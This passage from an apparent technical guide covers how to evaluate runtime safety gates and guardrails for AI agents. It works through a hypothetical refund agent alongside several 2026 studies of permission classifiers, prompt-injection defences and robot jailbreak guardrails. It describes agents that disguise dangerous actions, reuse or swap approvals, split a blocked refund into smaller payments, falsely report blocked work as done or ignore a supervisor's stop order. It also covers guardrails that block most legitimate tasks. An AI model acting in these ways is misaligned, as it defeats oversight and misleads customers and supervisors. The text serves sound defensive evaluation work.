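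### Why precision collapses when unsafe actions are rare

The mix of cases also affects *precision*, the share of the gate's stops that were justified. Suppose a gate stops 95% of unsafe actions and 5% of acceptable ones. On a balanced suite of 1,000 cases, it stops 475 of the 500 unsafe actions and 25 of the 500 acceptable ones. Of its 500 stops, 475 were justified, so its precision is 95%.

Suppose the shop uses this gate on 10,000 real actions, of which 1% are unsafe. The gate stops 95 of the 100 unsafe actions and 5% of the 9,900 acceptable ones, which is 495. Only 95 of its 590 stops are justified, so its precision is about 16%. A supervisor who reviews the held refunds will find that roughly five in every six are fine, and may start approving them without looking.

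The gate is equally good in both settings. The general formula, with *d* for the share of unsafe actions it stops, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *u* for the share of all actions that are unsafe, is:

precision = *d* × *u* / (*d* × *u* + *f* × (1 − *u*))

To reach 95% precision when 1% of actions are unsafe, this gate would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05%, or one in 2,000 acceptable actions. A suite with forty acceptable cases is far too small to confirm a rate that low.

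Accuracy hides the problem because it is 95% on both the balanced suite and the real traffic. A gate that allowed every action would score higher on the real traffic, at 99%. The tester should therefore report the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, then calculate precision using the share of unsafe actions expected in practice. That share has to come from records of real use.

### VeriWeave Govern: 60,000 programmed labels and 150 human ones

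The gate in *VeriWeave Govern*, published in September 2026, uses fixed rules to return one of three verdicts: allow, review or deny. If several rules match an action, the strictest verdict wins. An action that no rule covers goes to a person for review.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues generated 60,000 test cases, in 30 batches of 2,000, and used a program called an oracle to label them. The gate matched 98.88% of the labels and never allowed an action that the oracle would have stopped. Two simpler access-control methods matched 58.6% and 49.5%. However, the oracle applied the same principles about evidence and review as the gate, and the simpler methods couldn't represent them. The result is good evidence that the gate's code does what its developers intended, but it doesn't show whether they intended the right thing.

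The two human annotators labeled a different set of 150 constructed cases, based on EU and Austrian law, so no one checked the 60,000 programmed labels by hand. For the 150 cases, the developers had drafted 50 labels each of allow, review and deny. The annotators chose allow for 80, review for 20 and deny for 50.

The annotators agreed with each other on all 150 cases and with the draft labels on 120, or 80%. Chance agreement with these totals would be one third, which gives a kappa of (0.80 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 0.70. In all 30 disagreements, the developers wanted a review and both annotators would have allowed the action.

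The gate also scored 80% against the annotators' labels. It again allowed nothing it should have stopped, and all 30 of its errors were unnecessary reviews. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues attribute these errors to the policy that produced the cautious draft labels, so the gate would apparently have scored 100% against the developers' own labels. The annotators wanted 80 of the actions allowed, so the gate's false-alarm rate was 30 out of 80, or 37.5%.

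Two other policy engines, OPA and Cedar, made the same kind of error 30 times when loaded with equivalent rules. This suggests the fault lies in the policy, not in VeriWeave's code. Gemma 4 31B, a language model that received the facts and summaries of the law, matched 97.3% of the labels. It sent only one action to review unnecessarily, but it also sent three to review that it should have denied.

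Two people rarely agree on all 150 questions about regulation, so the cases were probably fairly clear-cut. If so, the suite provides little evidence of how the gate handles cases on which experts would disagree. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues call for more legal reviewers and for cases from real deployments.

### When one person writes the rules, the cases and the labels

Suppose the shop's policy limits refunds to $100 per order, but the developer thinks the limit applies to each payment. The developer builds the gate that way, writes a case with three $80 refunds on one order, and labels all three "allow". The gate scores 100%, even though it lets an agent refund $240 without approval. Scoring is circular when the same person writes the rules, the cases and the labels, so it can reveal coding mistakes but not a misunderstanding of the policy.

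The scoring method can be circular too, as in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, May 2026). The study compared two ways of governing a language model that decides synthetic banking cases, with 300 cases per condition. One was a written policy in the prompt. The other added mechanical controls outside the model, including fixed rules that decide some cases without it.

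The researchers focused mainly on deferrals, in which the system leaves the decision to a person. They counted a deferral as vacuous if its explanation was too vague or gave too little reasoning. With the mechanical controls, the share of vacuous deferrals fell from 27.3% to 7.4%.

Most of that improvement comes from the scoring. When a fixed rule defers a case, it fills in a template that names the threshold and the missing information. The study gives every such deferral a perfect score, without applying the checklist it uses for the model's own text. Of the deferrals the model wrote itself under the mechanical controls, about 41% were vacuous. Together, the two figures imply that the model wrote only about 18% of the deferrals in that condition. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González report this breakdown and say that the gain came from taking clear-cut decisions away from the model.

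In an example from their appendix, rules produce eight of 15 deferrals and the model writes the other seven, three of which are vacuous. The vacuous share is 3 out of 15, or 20%, for the whole system, but 3 out of 7, or 43%, for the model. Adding more deferrals from templates would lower the 20% further without improving the model's writing.

The templates may help a reviewer, since they name a specific gap in the file, but the study assumes their quality instead of measuring it. Running the checklist on them would not establish their quality, because it gives credit for phrases such as "specifically" and "pending verification", and the template printed in the paper contains both. A fairer test would mix the two kinds of deferral, hide their origin, and ask bank staff which ones they could act on.

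The study's accuracy figures have a related weakness. Accuracy rose from 42.2% with the written policy to 90.9% with the mechanical controls, but the scoring rules that determined the correct answers used risk scores, regulatory flags and the completeness of the file, which the mechanical gates also checked. Both the rules and the gates were built from thresholds, which gave the gates an advantage.

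In another condition, the researchers removed information from the cases, and accuracy with the mechanical controls dropped to 38.8%. They had set the correct answers before removing the information, so a gate that deferred an incomplete case could be marked wrong. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González take the drop as evidence that good governance and task accuracy can diverge. Some of the drop may simply reflect outdated labels, since the right answer has to be decided again once a tester changes the facts of a case.

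### The separation-of-duties study

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, September 2026) tests an oversight layer between an agent and a computer's operating system. A gate judges each action, a separate program runs it, an auditor reviews the log, and a sandbox limits which files the agent can change.

The suite has 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions, 122 attempts to disguise such actions, 31 attempts to tamper with or reuse an approval, and 32 cases in which Jing deliberately broke part of the system. Each case lists the verdict a secure policy should return, and a separate field records what the system did. Jing froze the suite before testing any version and never changed it to suit one. The main results leave out five disguised actions that the computer could not have run anyway, so these don't count as actions the layer stopped.

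With the full layer, 9 of the remaining 117 disguised actions got through, or 7.7%, compared with 98.3% when the agent acted directly. At first, the layer seemed to deny 11 of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 20.4%. Jing reviewed each denial and found that five resulted from errors in the test's simulation of the sandbox, which had treated reading a file as changing it. That left 6 denials out of 54, or 11.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.2% to 22.2%.

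The gate had allowed all six of the denied tasks, but the sandbox then refused them because it permitted changes in fewer folders than the gate did. Making the gate more lenient would not have prevented these denials. The shop could have the same problem if its gate allowed refunds of up to $100 but its payment system rejected any over $80.

Jing also ran many of the disguised actions against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) took effect, almost exactly the simulated rate. But the simulation had predicted that five different actions would take effect. Comparing only the percentages would have made the simulation look accurate.

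For comparison, Jing asked three language models to judge cases without the gate, using a prompt that required approval before any dangerous action. Claude Opus 5, one of the three, permitted 53 of 59 disguised actions (89.8%), while the layer permitted 9 of 117. However, the models judged a different sample of 150 cases, and their results are majority votes over five runs. Jing therefore treats the comparison as evidence only of the direction of the difference, not its size.

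In its headline figures, Jing counts escalations (requests for approval) as permission, on the assumption that an agent might approve its own request. A dangerous action therefore counted as permitted even if the model asked for approval, as the prompt required. With a real supervisor answering, fewer than 53 of the actions might have gone ahead. The gate's own results are counted the same way.

The tests also exposed four defects, none of which a design review had found:

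- An undefined variable made part of the gate crash on every request. The system turned each crash into a denial, so the gate looked strict when part of it was not working.
- The log lost records when several processes wrote to it at once, from 9.7% of records with two writers to 31.3% with eight.
- An approval covered the description of an action but not the file that would run, so an agent could swap the file after getting approval.
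- An agent could use the same approval more than once.

### What prepared cases do well

Prepared cases run quickly when the gate uses fixed rules. VeriWeave processed 320 to 414 requests per second on a single machine, so 60,000 cases would take about three minutes. Model-based judgement costs more, with Jing's three models averaging $0.22 per decision, or about $500 for the 2,250 calls.

With a fixed-rule gate, the suite also works well as a regression test, which checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend running the saved cases against a new policy before activating it and listing every verdict that changes. If the shop raises its limit from $100 to $150, only the verdicts for refunds between those amounts should change. If the gate relies on a language model, each case needs to be run repeatedly. In Jing's tests, five runs of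 the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

Synthetic cases can easily include rare events. A forged approval might turn up once a year in the shop's real traffic, but a tester can write twenty versions in an afternoon. The VeriWeave suite includes outdated documents, forged signatures and large amounts of weak evidence submitted in place of one required document.

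A matched pair of cases can show exactly where a gate fails. If the gate correctly handles the $240 refund with the right approval but also allows it with an approval for another order, the fault must be in how it checks the order number. A tester can also switch off one check at a time and rerun the suite. When Mohsenzadegan and colleagues removed VeriWeave's check for contradictory evidence, accuracy fell only from 98.88% to 98.80%. But in about eight of every 10,000 cases, the gate now allowed an action it should have stopped, and the individual verdicts show which ones.

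The suite needs maintenance. After a change to the software, one of Jing's deliberate faults silently stopped taking effect. The share of faults that the system appeared to handle safely fell from 87.5% to 81.2%, although its behaviour was no less safe. Once Jing repaired the fault injection, the figure returned to 87.5%.

Some defects also stay hidden until an action runs. In Jing's test of swapped files, two of seven variants deleted a decoy file before the fix, and none did afterwards. The reusable approval had an ordinary verdict in the records, and the defect appeared only when Jing used an approval a second time.

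## Measuring behaviour on live tasks with the layer on and off

A prepared case ends with the gate's verdict, but in a live task the agent continues and may drop the request, look for another route, or tell the customer that a refund has gone through when it hasn't. To measure this, a tester needs tasks with enough problems to activate the layer, and a record of each run that includes what the agent did after the verdict.

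### Three kinds of live task

A live suite needs routine tasks, stress tasks and *near-boundary tasks*, which are permitted tasks that resemble forbidden ones. The shop can draw its routine tasks at random from past conversations, after replacing customers' details. It can write stress tasks from its refund policy and past frauds, or inject faults, as Hakim and colleagues did with ANNEAL. Its near-boundary tasks might include a $95 refund, a $240 refund that a supervisor really has approved, and a worried customer's question about how refund fraud works.

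Cartagena and Teixeira designed the permitted scenarios in their benchmark this way. In pharmaceuticals, for example, the agent had to summarise side effects across a whole trial, which it could do without opening any patient's record. A gate that blocks such a request is reacting to its subject rather than to the data it requires.

Ambiguous requests can also cause more failures than attacks do. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested a system that scores a model's answers and its proposed tool calls. In their experiment on written answers, edge-case prompts produced more failing answers than openly adversarial prompts in all four models. They suggest that an obvious attack triggers the model's own refusals, while an ambiguous request does not.

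The three kinds of task need separate results because a pooled figure depends on how many of each the tester wrote. Suppose the shop runs 100 of each. With the layer off, the agent issues wrongful refunds in one routine task and 50 stress tasks. With it on, the agent issues them in only five tasks, all of them stress tasks. The pooled rate falls from 17% to 1.7%, or about 15 percentage points. If the shop ran 300 stress tasks instead, with the same rates for each kind, the pooled rate would fall from 30% to 3%, or 27 points, although the layer is no better. If the layer also wrongly stops 20 near-boundary tasks, those errors affect 6.7% of the smaller suite but only 4% of the larger one.

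The mix of scenarios within the stress suite also affects the results. Under neutral prompts, the six models in the GAP benchmark avoided forbidden calls in an average of 56% of runs in the employment scenarios but only 20% in the education scenarios. The same models would therefore look almost three times as safe in a suite of only employment scenarios as in one of only education scenarios.

A stress task is only useful if something can go wrong in it. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave malicious instructions to a simulated household robot. Even without a guardrail, only 47.74% of the instructions led to harm, so in more than half of the runs there was no harm to prevent. A tester can try out stress tasks in the off arm and replace those in which nothing goes wrong. The comparison should use fresh runs, because reusing the runs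 that were used to select the tasks would make the off arm look worse than it is.

### What to record on every run

The same seven measures apply to all three kinds of task and to every arm.

| Measure | What to record | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Every unsafe action the agent requests, and when | It requests an unapproved $240 refund |
| Activations | Every point where the layer intervenes or would have done | The gate holds the refund |
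| Completed effects | Unsafe changes in the environment | The test ledger shows a $240 payment |
| Task success | Whether the agent met the legitimate request | The customer gets the $40 owed |
| False alarms | Acceptable actions the layer stops | The gate holds an approved refund |
| Delay | Time the layer takes, and total time for the run | The customer waits for a supervisor |
| Behaviour after a refusal | The agent's next actions and its final message | It asks for approval, or splits the payment |

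Evaluators have to count attempted forbidden calls from the tool-call log, because the agent's written reply is a poor guide to them. Under prompts that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 ended 266 runs in the GAP benchmark with a refusal that revealed no personal data. In 211 of them (79.3%), it had already made a forbidden call. In some of these runs, the model may have looked at the data and then decided not to share it. But a forbidden call to the shop's payment system would have sent the money before the model refused.

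Testers can most easily misjudge false alarms when they label whole tasks instead of individual actions. The GAP benchmark includes 3,887 runs of permitted tasks, and its rules flagged a call in 147 of them, or 3.8%. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 92 of these. One task asked for a single logging setting, and the model fetched it and then requested the entire configuration file. Cartagena and Teixeira count this as a false positive because the task was legitimate. But the second call went well beyond the task, and many system owners would want a gate to stop it.

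Measurements of delay can also mislead, because a run that the layer stops early takes less time. In the robot study, one version of a guardrail called EMBGuard appeared to make the agent faster, with safe tasks taking 0.96 times as long as they did without a guardrail. But its checks did take time, which Wang and colleagues measured separately at under a second per task. A tester who wants to know how long customers will wait should compare only the tasks that the agent completed in both arms.

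### Does enforcement change what agents attempt?

Cartagena and Teixeira ran all three arms on live tasks over two days in February 2026. The scenarios covered pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure, and each of these six fields had four or five mock tools. Six models ran every scenario under three system prompts, in two wordings and three modes, with three repetitions, which produced the 17,420 usable runs. The model calls cost about $120, so most of the expense of such a test is in designing it.

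One wording named the tool to use, and the other only described the goal. Comparing the two tested whether models made forbidden calls simply because the user had named the tool. Under neutral prompts, the wording made a detectable difference only for GPT-5.2.

Silent observation had no detectable effect on the models' behaviour. For each model, under neutral prompts, the share of runs without a forbidden attempt differed by at most 2.7 percentage points between the Unmonitored and Observe modes. The tester can therefore treat the Observe logs as a fair record of what these models do without a layer.

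Enforcement made no detectable difference to attempts either. The largest gap between Unmonitored and Enforce was 4.5 points. With about 252 runs per model in each mode, the test could reliably detect only differences of 10 to 13 points or more, so it could have missed a smaller deterrent effect.

The benchmark's counting method would produce this result even if refusals greatly reduced later forbidden calls. A run counts as unsafe once it contains one forbidden call. Enforcement becomes visible to the model only when the layer refuses a call, and the layer refuses exactly the calls that the benchmark counts as forbidden. The run therefore already counts as unsafe at the first refusal, whatever the model does afterwards. Before that point, the modes differ only in that Enforce removes personal data from the results of permitted calls, so the 4.5-point difference is probably noise.

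Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that runtime governance is "a catch layer, not a behavioral modifier". Their results support calling it a catch layer, but showing that it doesn't modify behaviour would require a test that counts what agents do after a refusal.

A related problem is that the prompt told the model in every mode, including Unmonitored, to read the reason and adjust its approach if the system denied a tool call. A model in the off arm therefore had reason to expect a gate that wasn't there. In one Enforce run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that the user was trying to manipulate it but still requested four production credentials, reasoning that the tools' own access controls would block the requests if necessary. The layer blocked them. If models often rely on a gate like this, an off arm that keeps the instruction but removes the gate will look worse than a system that never had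 either. A fourth arm without the instruction would show how large this effect is.

Enforcement had a much clearer effect on leaks. In the benchmark, a leak is a forbidden call followed by personal data in the model's reply. Under neutral prompts, enforcement reduced the leak rate by 6 points (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 31 points (GLM-4.7). The reductions were similar under tool-encouraging prompts, at 5 to 34 points. They were smaller under safety-reinforced prompts, at 2 to 13 points, because the models leaked less to begin with.

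These reductions still leave many leaks. Averaged over the three modes, GLM-4.7 leaked data in 57% of its neutral-prompt runs. If it leaked equally often in the Unmonitored and Observe modes, its 31-point reduction implies rates of roughly 67% without enforcement and 36% with it. The same calculation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives about 13% and 7%. Enforcement seems to have roughly halved the leaks in both models. A team with this result would want to read the transcripts of the remaining leaks before relying on the layer, since a gate that blocks every forbidden call should allow few leaks.

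The same contracts, Cartagena and Teixeira's term for their written rules, both enforce the policy and score the runs. This keeps the scoring consistent, but any forbidden action the contracts fail to recognise gets past the gate and then counts as safe. For example, an agent might make two permitted queries and combine the answers into something it should not know. The leak measure also misses such actions, because it counts only runs that contain a recognised forbidden call. An independent scorer would fix this. The shop could compare its test ledger with the refunds a supervisor would have approved, without using the gate's rules.

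### Prompts and models that avoid tools

The system prompt changed the attempt rate far more than enforcement did. The first three columns of figures in the table give the percentage of forbidden-data runs in which the agent attempted nothing forbidden. The last two columns apply to neutral prompts only.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety-reinforced | Tool-encouraging | Runs with no tool call | Safe, among runs with a tool call |
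|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 | 74 | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 | 22 | 11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 | 21 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 | 7 | 14 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 | 19 | 14 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 | 14 | 11 |

The spread across prompts was 21 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 57 points for GPT-5.2. The prompts differed by only a few sentences at the end. The safety-reinforced version included an instruction to check that each action was authorised, and the tool-encouraging version included one to call tools proactively. If the two arms of an ablation differed by even one such sentence, its effect could easily obscure the effect of the gate.

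A high score is not necessarily a sign of good judgement, as the last two columns show. A model that calls no tools cannot make a forbidden call, so the benchmark counts it as safe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called no tools in 74% of its neutral-prompt runs. When it did use a tool, it avoided forbidden calls only 24% of the time. Counting only runs with tool calls also shrinks the gap between the six models from 59 points to 13. This comparison is not quite fair to Claude, because using no tools may be the right response to a forbidden request, and those runs are excluded. But Claude's overall score of 80% could come from recognising forbidden requests or from rarely using tools.

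When the prompt encouraged DeepSeek V3.2 to use tools, its score rose from 21% to 50%, while every other model's score fell. But its average number of tool calls dropped from 3.4 to 1.8 per run, and the share of runs with no calls rose from 7% to 35%. Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain why encouragement had this effect. In runs where the model used a tool, its score rose only from 14% to 22%.

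If the agent takes fewer unsafe actions with the layer on, but also far fewer actions of every kind, the layer may simply be making the agent passive. Testers can check for this by reporting the number of tool calls in each arm and the success rate on routine and near-boundary tasks.

### How much harm the layer prevents, and how much work it costs

Verma and colleagues ran a smaller comparison with four models and 400 scenarios, covering financial transactions, healthcare data, email, files and databases, and system administration. Three annotators agreed on which scenarios were unsafe, so the scoring did not depend on the layer's own rules. One version of the layer checked only the agent's written text. Another checked each proposed tool call before it ran, and a third did the same and let the agent revise its plan after a refusal.

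| Condition | Unsafe tool calls executed | False alarms | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 10.6% | – | 70.2% |
| Check on text only | 8.1% | 2.0% | 71.0% |
| Check before each tool call | 7.7% | 2.2% | 70.8% |
| Check plus plan revision | 7.1% | 1.7% | 71.3% |

With the full layer, the share of runs without an unsafe execution rose from 89.4% to 92.9%. Verma and colleagues correctly describe this as a 33% reduction in unsafe executions, though about two thirds still happened. The three versions of the layer performed too similarly in this study to rank.

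The reductions also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the text check reduced unsafe executions from 8.0% to 2.4%, while the check on tool calls reduced them only to 6.8%. Verma and colleagues explain that when this model refuses in text, it usually doesn't act either. For GPT-5.3, the rate started at 16.8%, and no version brought it below 13.2%.

Reported task completion is 70.2% to 71.3% in the paper's text but 34% to 38% in a figure caption, which does not explain the difference. Both ranges suggest that the layer did little to reduce task completion, though the second allows for a change of up to four points in either direction. The paper also reports 1,600 runs per condition, but its percentages of unsafe executions fit 1,000 runs. This would make sense if 250 of the 400 scenarios were unsafe and the rates covered only those.

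The guardrails' drawbacks varied much more in the robot study. Wang and colleagues tested six guardrails in turn on the same simulated household agent, using 300 unsafe tasks, under five kinds of attack, and 300 safe tasks. The table gives results for agents that used GPT-4o to plan. The Llama Guard and EMBGuard rows are for versions that check the agent's plan before it acts, with and without an image of the room.

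| Guardrail | Malicious tasks ending in harm | Safe tasks wrongly stopped | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.74% | – | 64.77% |
| AgentSpec | 35.55% | 3.36% | 63.76% |
| Llama Guard, text and image | 34.11% | 11.71% | 57.86% |
| EMBGuard, text and image | 31.15% | 19.40% | 50.50% |
| Llama Guard, text only | 21.18% | 21.67% | 53.00% |
| EMBGuard, text only | 19.62% | 31.10% | 45.82% |
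| RoboSafe | 5.75% | 91.00% | 11.33% |

AgentSpec, which applies fixed rules to each action, preserved the most work. RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but it intervened in all but 9% of safe tasks and made tasks take 4.45 times as long. The agent still completed 11.33% of safe tasks with RoboSafe on, so some tasks succeeded despite an intervention. Testers should therefore count wrongly stopped actions and failed tasks separately.

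Whether RoboSafe is worth having depends on how common attacks are. If one task in 1,000 were malicious, an agent with RoboSafe would complete about 1,270 fewer ordinary tasks for every harm prevented than an agent with no guardrail. With AgentSpec, it would complete about 83 fewer. The AgentSpec figure is very rough because it is based on a drop of one percentage point, or about three tasks out of 300.

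Wang and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between safety and usefulness, but some guardrails were better than others on both. Text-only Llama Guard allowed less harm than EMBGuard with text and image, and the agent completed more safe tasks with it. The best balance came from a version of Llama Guard that reads only the instruction, before the agent starts planning. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner, it reduced harm from 41.91% to 17.69% of malicious tasks, while completion of safe tasks fell only from 61.87% to 59.20%.

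Another guardrail, RoboGuard, reduced harm by more than its counted interventions can explain. With GPT-4o, it intervened in about 18% of the malicious tasks, and the harm rate fell from 47.74% to 23.85%. Even if every intervention had prevented a harm, the rate would have fallen only to about 30%. With DeepSeek-V3.2, RoboGuard intervened in about 7% of malicious tasks, and harm fell by 18 percentage points. Wang and colleagues credit RoboGuard's replanning, which requires the agent to write a new plan after a violation. Either the count of interventions leaves out some of that replanning, or RoboGuard affects the agent in some way other than by stopping it. An observe-only arm would help distinguish these explanations.

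### When a single outcome misleads

A badly governed system can look better than a well-governed one when judged only by task success. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) compared four simulated robot systems on 125 scenarios. The scenarios tested whether each system used only permitted actions, coped with degraded sensors, recovered from faults, handled software upgrades and obeyed a human who intervened. The governance score averages four groups of measures of these behaviours, and a perfect score is 1.

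Three of the systems had no governance layer. Their task success rates were similar, at 88.0% to 89.6%, but their governance scores were 0.58, 0.64 and 0.72. The fourth system added a governance filter to the one with the lowest governance score, so comparing those two systems is a governance-off ablation. The filter raised the governance score from 0.58 to 0.94 and reduced task success from 89.6% to 69.6%.

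That drop of 20 points is 25 tasks. Of these, twelve came from the scenarios with a human override, five from upgrades, four from restricted actions, three from degraded sensors and one from faults, with 25 scenarios in each group. In the override scenarios, a supervisor told the robot to stop or changed the conditions of its task. The system without a filter ignored all of these orders and scored 100% on task success, while the filtered system obeyed them all and scored 52%. So at least some of the "lost" tasks are probably ones the supervisor no longer wanted. A tester can avoid counting these as failures by redefining success whenever the instructions change during a run.

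The governance score can also mislead. It includes the completeness of the system's logs, so a system that keeps no record of its permission checks loses points even when it behaves well. All four systems scored close to 1 on recovery from faults, so that component does little to distinguish them. The separate measures are easier to interpret. For example, in the scenarios with restricted actions, the filter reduced the share of unauthorised actions from 34.1% to zero. Qin and colleagues built simplified versions of all four systems and wrote the policy tables that define a correct response, so the gaps may differ in size on real robots.

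They also measured whether the system asked for human review at the right times and recovered from failures, so that it could not score well by refusing everything. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* that a low attack rate alone does not guard against this. They gave agents legitimate tasks in which an attacker had planted harmful instructions. The agent should ignore those instructions and finish the user's task. Their system, TRIAD, uses a guardrail model, Tri-Guard, which can allow a plan, refuse it, or return it with advice on removing the harmful part. They compared TRIAD with an earlier system, ToolSafe.

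These are the results for Kimi-2.5 when the attacker's instructions were in the material returned by a tool:

| System | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 60.17% | 57.72% | 3.38% |
| ToolSafe | 2.89% | 10.05% | 40.88% |
| TRIAD with Tri-Guard | 7.70% | 75.14% | 6.96% |

ToolSafe is the best of the three at stopping attacks, but the agent completed the user's task in only a tenth of the ToolSafe runs. Sun and colleagues say that such guardrails "suppress attacks largely by blocking or discouraging execution". Counting refusals would have understated how often tasks went unfinished, because the agent neither refused nor finished the task in at least 49% of the ToolSafe runs.

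The most useful single figure for tasks like these is the share of runs in which the agent completed the user's task and the attack failed. The table does not include this share, but its possible range can be calculated from the figures given. If *T* is the share of runs with the task completed and *A* the share with a successful attack, the share with both good outcomes is at least *T* − *A* (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *T* and 1 − *A*. It is therefore at most 10% for ToolSafe, at least 67% for TRIAD, and at most 40% with no guardrail. A tester with the individual runs can count the exact share.

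Sun and colleagues trained Tri-Guard, which made it more permissive. Averaged over four agents, the share of these attacks that succeeded rose from 5.4% before training to 7.8% after. The share of users' tasks completed rose from 26.5% to 72.7%. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm the attacks could do, and the untrained version might still be preferable for an agent that moves large sums of money.

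### What agents do after a refusal

Few studies carefully measure what an agent does after the layer refuses an action, although this determines whether the action stays blocked. In preliminary observations by Cartagena and Teixeira, some models stopped after a refusal, some repeatedly tried to get the same result with other tools, and a few reported completing a task the layer had blocked.

Verma and colleagues recorded 31 cases in which an agent revised its plan after a refusal, and the agent did not switch to another unsafe tool call in any of them. This is encouraging, but 31 cases are too few to rule out a problem that occurs once in 20 refusals. In the TRIAD study, the guardrail returned plans for revision 1,885 times, and 93.4% of these cases ended after one new attempt. A case ended when the guardrail allowed or refused the new plan, so the figure includes tasks that the agent abandoned.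 It also depends on the guardrail itself having classified the new plan as safe.

For the shop, a tester could sort the agent's behaviour after each refusal into a few categories:

- It tells the customer that the refund needs approval.
- It asks a supervisor.
- It repeats the same request.
- It tries for the same result another way, for instance with three payments of $80.
- It tells the customer that the money is on its way.

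The last of these is easy to miss, because the ledger shows no wrongful payment and the customer seems satisfied. The tester has to compare the agent's final message with the ledger.

To test whether refusals deter later attempts, the tester can give each stress task two separate opportunities for misconduct. A customer might first ask for an unapproved $240 refund on a coat, then for another on a pair of boots. Suppose each arm has 200 runs, and the agent attempts the first refund in 120 runs of each. It then attempts the second refund in 90 of those 120 runs in the observe-only arm, compared with 45 of 120 in the on arm, where the gate has just refused the first.

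The share of runs with at least one attempt would be similar in both arms, so the measure used in the GAP benchmark would show no deterrence. But among the runs with a first attempt, the refusal has halved the rate of second attempts, from 75% to 37.5%. The comparison is fair because the agent has no experience of the gate before its first attempt, so the 120 runs in each arm should be alike up to that point. The second opportunity must be a separate request. If the tester counted repeated attempts at the same refund, the on arm would look worse because agents in the off arm would have already refunded the coat and have no reason to try again.

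## From correct decisions to changed outcomes

A gate can classify nearly every prepared case correctly and still change little once an agent is acting, or classify cases poorly and still help. Multiplying four proportions shows where a good gate's effect can be lost.

### The chain from an attempt to a prevented effect

Suppose the shop runs its refund agent with the layer off, and the agent attempts an unsafe refund in a share *a* of the runs. With nothing to stop the payment, *a* is also the share of runs that end in a completed unsafe effect. The shop then switches the layer on. A share *c* of the attempts reaches the gate, and the gate catches a share *r* of those. Some agents then get the same money out another way, so let *s* be the share of blocked attempts that the agent doesn't complete later. The layer prevents a share *c* × *r* × *s* of the unsafe effects, so the fall in completed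 unsafe effects per run is:

fall ≈ *a* × *c* × *r* × *s*

The numbers in this table are invented. Both columns use the same gate and differ only in the share of runs with an attempt.

| Out of 1,000 runs | Stress suite | Routine suite |
|---|---|---|
| Agent attempts an unsafe refund (*a* = 60% or 2%) | 600 | 20 |
| Attempt reaches the gate (*c* = 0.8) | 480 | 16 |
| Gate catches it (*r* = 0.7) | 336 | 11 |
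| Agent doesn't complete it later (*s* = 0.9) | 302 | 10 |

The gate prevents half of the unsafe refunds on both the stress suite and routine work. That lowers the rate of unsafe refunds by about 30 percentage points on the stress suite and about 1 point on routine work. A team that publishes only the 30-point drop makes the gate look thirty times as useful as it would be in routine work.

A synthetic decision suite measures only *r*, one minus the miss rate, on actions the tester wrote. In this example, raising *r* to 100% would still leave 28% of the unsafe refunds, because some never reach the gate and others go through later by another route.

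The formula assumes at most one unsafe attempt per run. Suppose the agent makes three separate unsafe attempts in a run, and the layer has an even chance of preventing each one. The layer still halves the number of unsafe effects on average, but it prevents all three in only one run in eight, so seven in eight of these runs still end with at least one unsafe effect.

The formula also assumes that the gate doesn't alter *a*. Cartagena and Teixeira detected no such change in the GAP benchmark, but refusals might discourage later attempts, and a prompt that mentions a gate might encourage them. Another assumption is that any attempt the gate doesn't stop will succeed, which is wrong if another safeguard comes later. All four shares have to come from the same tasks, because the same gate can have very different catch rates on different work. Multiplying *r* from a published test by the shop's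 own *a* could therefore give the wrong result.

### One classifier, very different miss rates

Claude Code is a coding agent that normally asks the user to approve risky steps. Its auto mode instead uses a classifier, which reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and blocks actions the user hasn't authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 generated attempts to leak data and 17% of real actions in which the agent had overstepped. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a miss rate of 70.3%.

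Claude Sonnet 4.6 received 128 requests in isolated containers with mock commands. The requests covered four kinds of maintenance: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. Each request had a clear goal, but many were vague about the targets. A fixed policy determined which targets the user had authorised, and a language model compared each action with that policy. A human who checked 50 of these judgements agreed with 44.

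The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were unsafe. Of those, 91 reached the classifier, which blocked 27 and missed 64.

Ji and colleagues warn that the 70.3% is not comparable with the 17%, which they describe as a figure for production traffic. The 17% actually comes from 52 actions that Anthropic picked from its employees' sessions because someone had refused them or flagged them afterwards. People had noticed these accidents, so they were probably more conspicuous than most. The benchmark deliberately puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and a job the agent may cancel can have a name only one letter different from a job it must leave alone.

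The classifier also doesn't receive the tool outputs that might show who owns a job. Anthropic withholds them so that hostile text can't influence the verdict, and accepts that the classifier sometimes can't determine where the agent got a target. The benchmark focuses on cases where that information matters.

False alarms varied just as much, from 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls to 31.9% of the safe actions that the classifier evaluated in the benchmark. None of these figures holds for every setting, so a team that wants *r* for its own work has to measure it on that work.

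### Actions the classifier never evaluated

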